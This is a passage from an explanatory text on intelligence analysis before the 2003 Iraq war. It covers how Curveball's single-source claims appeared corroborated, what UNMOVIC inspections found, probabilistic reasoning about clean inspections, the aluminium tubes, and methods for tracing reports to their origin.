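Repetition made the evidence seem stronger. The commission warned that frequent items on one subject in the president's daily briefing could look like new confirmation even when they all came from the same source. A reader who saw a German report, a DIA report and a CIA assessment might think three agencies had discovered the same thing, even if the only witness was Curveball and the DIA and CIA were both relying on what he told the Germans. The agencies produced this apparent agreement themselves, whereas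 the deceiver arranged it in the wartime example of four reports from Kent.

Technical work could also be mistaken for confirmation. The commission's report said that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that nobody had built a replica and that there had apparently been only drawings. Even a working replica would have shown only that Iraq could have built such a laboratory.

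After the invasion, American forces found trucks that the Bush administration presented as the missing laboratories. British, American and UN weapons inspectors concluded in May 2003 that Iraq had used them to make hydrogen for weather balloons, but the administration maintained its position for eight months. The trucks were physical evidence separate from Curveball's reports, but officials had apparently interpreted them in the light of his story.

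### What clean sites meant in 2003

Inspectors had returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, now working for UNMOVIC. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that inspectors looking for mobile production facilities had seen food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment but had found no evidence of banned activity.

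Inspectors also obtained evidence that Iraq had destroyed biological weapons in 1991, as it claimed. In February 2003 Iraqi workers started digging up the remains of 157 bombs at a former destruction site. By 16 March inspectors had counted 104, eight of them still whole.

Iraq had begun the excavation three days before telling UNMOVIC, so inspectors could not be sure where the first pieces came from. But Iraq supplied videotapes of the early digging, and corrosion showed that the metal had been underground for some time. Liquid from two bombs contained DNA from the same anthrax strain that Iraq had declared. This match was stronger evidence for Iraq's account than the videotapes, which Iraq controlled. However, the laboratory results came out only after the invasion in March.

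Analysts had good reasons not to treat every clean site as proof of innocence. UNSCOM (1997) had described a policy of "systematic concealment" dating from 1991, and Al Hakam had looked like a civilian factory. American agencies had also underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war. But inspectors now had repeated access to sites and could follow up specific claims. If those claims were true, at least some visits should have produced evidence.

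How much the estimate should have changed depends on how likely an inspection was to detect a hidden programme. Suppose an analyst put the chance that one existed at 80%, and thought that each inspection had a 10% chance of detecting it if it did. Twenty clean inspections would reduce the analyst's estimate to about 33%. If each inspection had only a 1% chance of detecting the programme, the estimate would fall only to about 77%.

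This assumes that the inspections fail independently. If Iraq had advance warning of every visit, or if the laboratories were always somewhere else, all 20 might provide little more evidence than one. An analyst who believed this could reasonably have changed the estimate very little.

Finding nothing at a site should never, on its own, have raised the estimated probability that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there is no programme as when there is a hidden one. According to the commission, some analysts treated contrary information as evidence that Iraq was still concealing its weapons. They had also begun to require evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, which made their theory very hard to disprove. This was a severe form of the tendency Heuer described, in which analysts explain away contrary evidence.

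The clearest example was the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes for ordinary rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story. After the war, investigators found that rockets were the best explanation.

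Import records had helped expose Al Hakam because UNSCOM compared the purchase of growth medium with its supposed civilian use and found a huge mismatch. The analysts who assessed the tubes concentrated instead on whether a centrifuge *could* use them, and gave too little weight to how well they fitted a rocket. A purchase is strong evidence of a weapons programme only if the innocent explanation fits it much less well.

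### Tracing reports to their origin

Analysts can judge whether reports are independent by tracing each one back to the person, document or instrument that produced it. Almost 100 reports on the mobile laboratories would have traced back to one asylum seeker. Tracing is difficult because agencies often hide an informant's identity, even from their own analysts. Two reports can have different numbers, dates and descriptions of the source but come from the same person.

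American standards address part of this problem. Intelligence Community Directive 203, revised in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The factors it lists include a source's access to the information, motives and possible bias, and the possibility of deception. Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reports behind their conclusions. A reader can then see when two statements are based on the same report, but may still be unable to tell when two reports came from the same informant.

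Tracing also has to continue after publication. The commission said a uniform rule for recalling or reissuing discredited reports could have kept the known fabricator's account out of later assessments. Such a rule would also need a record of every assessment that used the report, because the false claim could otherwise remain in a summary that no longer named its source.

Another test is to ask who could have shaped the evidence and how much effort or risk that would have involved. By this test, foreign suppliers' records deserve more weight than Iraq's hospital delivery notes, even if the suppliers' records are fewer. Those who could have shaped an informant's account include interviewers, translators, exile groups and the informant himself, who may want money or asylum.

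The evidence that these tests work comes mostly from looking back at cases such as Al Hakam and Curveball. Investigators usually study such cases because something went badly wrong, so their reports don't show how often the same tests would lead analysts to reject a truthful informant. A rule requiring two independent origins would have kept Curveball's claims out of the 2002 estimate, but it would also have excluded a genuine engineer's claims if no one else had been willing to talk.

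Checking whether someone coached a source also has limits. After the war, many people suspected that the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, had coached Curveball. The CIA found no evidence that this group or any other organisation had directed him, according to The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns*. An analyst who checked only for outside influence might therefore have cleared him, so the agencies also needed to check whether he had seen what he described.
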